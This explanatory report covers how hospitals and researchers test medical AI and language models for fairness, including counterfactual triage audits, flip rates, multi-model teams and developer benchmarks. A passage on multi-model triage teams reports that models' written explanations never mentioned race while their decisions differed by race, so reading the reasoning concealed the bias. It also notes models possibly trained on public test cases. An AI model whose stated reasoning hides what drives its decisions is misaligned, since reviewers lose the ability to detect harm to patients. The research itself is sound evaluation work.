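The survey could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking, for one named tool, which groups the hospital compared, how many cases the smallest group contained, and what the hospital did with the result. The 2026 questionnaire moves slightly in this direction by asking whether hospitals routinely use particular tools, such as a sepsis alert or an algorithm that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it does not ask how hospitals tested those tools.

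### A thorough review at Stanford

Stanford Health Care reviews AI tools under a framework called FURM (Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models). Each review consists of an ethical assessment, a simulation of how useful the tool would be, a cost estimate, and a monitoring plan. Reviewers therefore consider both fairness and whether the tool is worth having.

The ethical assessment relies on interviews. For the three tools described earlier, Mahamadou and colleagues asked 28 people whether they had concerns about how the developers had trained the model, and whether some patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed.

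Interviewees thought 11 groups were at risk, six with the laboratory test tool, four with the readmission tool and one with the tool for detecting a rare heart condition. A standard comparison by sex and ethnicity would not have singled out most of these groups.

Interviews are especially valuable where statistics cannot give an answer. The heart condition affects about one person in 500. If it is equally common among patients who have an electrocardiogram, a hospital would need to test about 50,000 patients from a group to find 100 cases. Interviewing cardiologists and patients about whom the tool might miss is much quicker, though it yields suspicions rather than measurements.

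The interviews changed which groups should be checked for bias. A hospital still needs a numerical audit, like the one Stanford ran on its two mortality models, to measure gaps in those groups.

In the survey, even a quick comparison of false alarms in men and women would count as an evaluation with the hospital's own data, but FURM's interviews strictly would not, because they use no patient records.

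Careful hospitals may also adopt new technology more slowly. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that were already using generative AI with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than hospitals that did only one. Hospitals that did none were also less likely to be early users, so testing itself may not cause the delay.

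### Outside pressure to test

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025. In June 2026 it launched a certification for health care organisations, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. The certification's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, safety and performance monitoring, and transparency and training. They align with guidance from the Coalition for Health AI.

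Hospitals have lacked a reason to test their AI for bias, and certification could give them one, particularly once developers no longer have to supply the source attributes. Its effect will depend on whether assessors ask for results by patient group or accept a written policy. Certification is also voluntary, and the hospitals most likely to apply already have an AI committee and staff to run the tests. The independent hospitals that test least would benefit more from a requirement that came with technical help.

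There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Ganesh and colleagues' interviews with British radiology staff help explain why a hospital might not test its AI for bias, but they are too few to show how many British hospitals do.

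## Are medical language models tested for fairness?

Researchers test some medical language models for fairness, but most studies leave it out. *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that 278 of 1,035 studies evaluating these models (27%) assessed bias. The main developers publish overall scores on health questions and results from general tests of stereotyping, but neither shows whether a model treats similar patients alike.

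### Why the usual test does not fit

An ordinary subgroup evaluation compares a tool's alerts with a recorded outcome. A language model that drafts a reply to a patient raises no alert, and many different replies could be good, so an evaluator has no label or decision threshold with which to calculate sensitivity. Researchers have to grade the text instead, often using a second language model, and the grader may be biased too. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used a language model as the grader, and none tested whether it was fair to different patient groups.

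The patient's demographic group is often unknown as well. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot may never mention their ethnicity, so the company that runs the chatbot cannot compare its answers by ethnic group.

A single model is also used for many tasks, and its settings affect the results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran the same version of Google's Gemma 3 on a local computer and through a commercial service. The commercial copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, although its pain ratings were nearly the same. The two copies differed in numerical precision, software and prompt format, so the cause is unclear. But a hospital that tested only one copy would have learned little about the doses the other recommends.

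Ordinary subgroup evaluation is still possible when a language model has a narrow task, such as assigning a triage level, and the hospital knows what happened to the patients.

### Changing only the patient's group

The usual substitute is the counterfactual test. The evaluator submits a case, changes only the patient's stated group, submits it again and compares the answers. The first version might describe a White man with a broken thigh bone, and the second a Black woman with the same injury and vital signs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase at a time to emergency cases, such as a statement that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. The evaluator does not need to know the right answer, because the test only measures whether the answer changes.

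The flip rate is the share of pairs with different answers. It needs a baseline, because language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change even when the case doesn't. *Instability Floors* (2026) found that in models carrying out clinical tasks in several steps, between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeated actions differed, depending on the model. A flip rate of 12% would therefore be worrying in the most consistent model but not in the least consistent one.

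The direction of the changes also matters. If the female version of the case gets more urgent triage in half of the changed pairs and the male version does in the other half, the model is inconsistent but favours neither sex on average.

Some evaluators signal race through a name, because a model may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race. But results based on a single name can be misleading. In the pain study, Gemma seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. When Young and Matthews looked at the two White male names separately, the average difference was 0.13 points for Greg Baker and 0.01 for Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

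A model can also pass a counterfactual test and still work worse for one group. Suppose a model treats only crushing chest pain as urgent and ignores the patient's sex, so changing "man" to "woman" never changes its answer. If 80% of men and 60% of women having a heart attack report such pain, the model will find 80% of the men's heart attacks but only 60% of the women's. The test keeps the description of the illness fixed, so it cannot detect differences in how an illness appears or how staff record it, which only data from real patients can reveal.

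### When a different answer is right

Some of a model's answers should change with the patient's group. For example, asking about pregnancy before an X-ray makes sense for a 30-year-old woman but not for a man. Young and Matthews (2026) therefore left 22 cases with sex-linked conditions out of their comparisons in *EQUITRIAGE*, a test of gender bias in emergency triage.

Other cases are harder to judge. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and changed only the patient's stated age and gender. Each model answered each version 30 times.

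| Model | Young women sent to the emergency room | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (raised pressure around the brain with no visible cause). The condition is indeed linked to women of childbearing age. For men, the models kept a tumour or other growth among the possible diagnoses. The difference in referrals disappeared at age 65.

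The difference in diagnosis has a medical basis, but the difference in urgency is hard to defend. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 men and 50 of every 1,000 women with these symptoms have a tumour, while 10 of the men and 100 of the women have the pressure condition. A woman is then twice as likely to have the pressure condition as a tumour, but her risk of a tumour is 5%, the same as a man's. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the experiment does not show how often models make this mistake.

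As with a pass mark, clinicians should decide which differences they would accept before anyone sees the results.

### Recent experiments disagree

According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran an early large experiment in 2025 that tested nine models for bias. They gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, varied details such as race, gender, income and housing, and collected over 1.7 million answers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models sometimes changed the triage priority, tests or treatment because of these details.

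*EQUITRIAGE* used 9,346 pairs of cases based on records from a Boston hospital, with the patient's gender and first name swapped. The five models had flip rates from 9.9% to 43.8%, all above the 5% limit Young and Matthews had set in advance. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate and slightly favoured women. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Its triage levels matched later hospital admissions almost equally well for both sexes, so an evaluator who checked only calibration would have found little wrong.

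Removing the patient's name, age and gender cut the flip rate of Gemini-3-Flash from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as its random variation, with little loss of agreement with human triage. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their agreement with human triage in all five cases and raised the flip rate in four.

The pain study found almost no bias. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on six cases written for the study and 50 from an existing collection. None of its 1,386 comparisons by race and sex remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On the 50 cases, nearly every difference in pain ratings was within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the six-case part of the study could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points. The few differences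 that held up within a single model all favoured Black patients.

The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's race or sex. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Young and Matthews suggest that newer training methods have removed the most direct forms of racial bias in short, simple tasks, but they did not test this explanation.

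UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that looked beyond race and sex. The team used emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source models chose which patient to prioritise, and did much better than chance. The researchers then added details to the records and checked whether the models switched to the wrong patient.

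In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports on 221,556 comparisons involving 18 kinds of patient detail. Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful than neutral wording for the same fact. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

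This design avoids the main weakness of most counterfactual tests, because the researchers knew which patient had needed care first. The results suggest that a hospital testing these models only by race would have missed the patients the models harmed most. However, the models chose between two patients at a time, while triage staff have to rank a whole waiting room. Both hospitals are also academic centres.

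### Teams of models

Developers increasingly combine several language models into a team that discusses a case before deciding, hoping that the models will correct one another's mistakes. This works if the mistakes are independent. If each of five models independently changes its answer wrongly in 10% of cases, a majority will do so in fewer than 1%. But if all five make the same mistake in the same cases, the majority will still be wrong in 10%.

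Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested such teams on 120 real emergency cases, changing only the word for the patient's race. Each team had five copies of one model. The researchers used five models and four ways of sharing answers: among all members, around a ring, along a chain or through a central member. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

In 57 of the 60 runs, the team gave Black patients more urgent triage on average than White patients with identical records, and in the other three there was no difference. The gaps were small, averaging 0.019 to 0.069 of a level on the five-level triage scale. A gap of 0.05 means, for example, that one Black patient in 20 moves up a level. All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments.

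Human triage tends to err in the opposite direction. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) cites an audit of 5.3 million American emergency visits in which staff gave Black patients too low a priority about 19% more often than White patients. Wang and colleagues reject the models' tendency as a correction for this, because urgency should depend on need and extra urgency for one group takes limited resources from others. They also found that the models more often exceeded the recorded triage level for Black patients. But hospital staff assigned those levels, so if staff underrate Black patients' needs, the comparison has the same kind of label bias as the care-management algorithm.

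Testing one model alone would have revealed this racial gap, but not how large it would be in a team. After the discussion, the gap was at least as large as before in 13 of the 20 combinations. With the model Qwen3, it nearly doubled when answers were shared in a chain, from 0.033 to 0.064, but shrank from 0.039 to 0.031 when the team had a central member. No single way of sharing answers was best for every model. These differences are small, and the researchers report them without significance tests.

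Discussion can also remove useful disagreement. In one case, three of the five members rated the Black version of the patient one level more urgent than the White version, while two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two joined the majority.

Reading the team's reasoning would not have revealed the racial difference in its decisions. In a rerun with two of the models, the members wrote 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed by race, and none mentioned race. Each decision looked reasonable by itself, and the difference appeared only when the researchers compared both versions of the case. They call this "disparity laundering".

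Instructing the team to be fair at the final step, or hiding race only at that step, made little difference because the earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Asking every member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the text given to every member eliminated the gap, with little effect on accuracy. This may work less well in a hospital, where real records may contain other clues to race.

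Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, also argue that fairness depends on how models interact. They base this on an experiment in which two models negotiate over hospital triage. A hospital that buys a system of interacting models should therefore test the complete system, even if the supplier has tested each model separately.

### How often do studies check?

The 27% from Gupta and colleagues covers studies up to June 2025. They also report rates for three specialties: 11.7% in psychiatry, 9.8% in oncology and 6.5% in radiology. All are far below 27%, so either studies in other fields check for fairness much more often or the reviewers counted the specialties differently.

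A second review, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), put 93 of 247 studies (38%) in a category called "fairness and inclusiveness". The share that compared patient groups is probably lower, because the terms that placed a study in this category included "concise" and "comprehensive" as well as "bias" and "fair". A study that rated whether answers were concise could therefore count.

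### What developers publish

OpenAI released the benchmark HealthBench in 2025. Physicians wrote grading criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, and a language model checks the answers against them. OpenAI reported results by theme, such as emergencies and global health, but not by patients' sex, age or ethnicity. A model could therefore get a high score while giving women worse advice than men. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes counterfactual tests to supplement such benchmarks, and compares six models' answers to 150 questions under six descriptions of the patient's race and sex.

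Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude 4, both from 2025, include results on BBQ, a general test of stereotyping. A typical BBQ question describes an older and a younger person and asks which of them is forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. A good score shows that the model avoids guessing from a stereotype, but does not show whether it would send both people to hospital if they had the same symptoms.

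A more relevant test is EquityMedQA, which Google researchers released in 2024. It consists of seven sets of medical questions, many of them designed to provoke biased answers. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rated the answers of Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. This was a research project, however, and does not show that Google runs the test on every new model. For MedGemma, its open medical model, Google advises developers who build on it to check performance with data that represents their own patients, which leaves the subgroup evaluation to them.

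Outside researchers have built larger tests. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, which has 4,806 pairs of questions. Across the twelve models tested on it, accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

Outside researchers also tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study its researchers published that February as the first independent safety evaluation of the product. They found that ChatGPT Health may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. According to a summary by datadrivenmed, the test needed only 960 answers, from 60 cases each tested under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether a relative played down the symptoms.

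Cost is therefore a poor excuse for a developer that publishes no such results. In the pain study, the answers from commercial services cost $14.68 in total, though designing the test and analysing the answers took further work. A bigger problem is that developers can train their models on public test cases, deliberately or by accident. The 50 cases in the pain study had been public since 2021, and Young and Matthews acknowledge that some models may have seen them in training. Outside evaluators could avoid this by keeping some cases private and publishing only the results.
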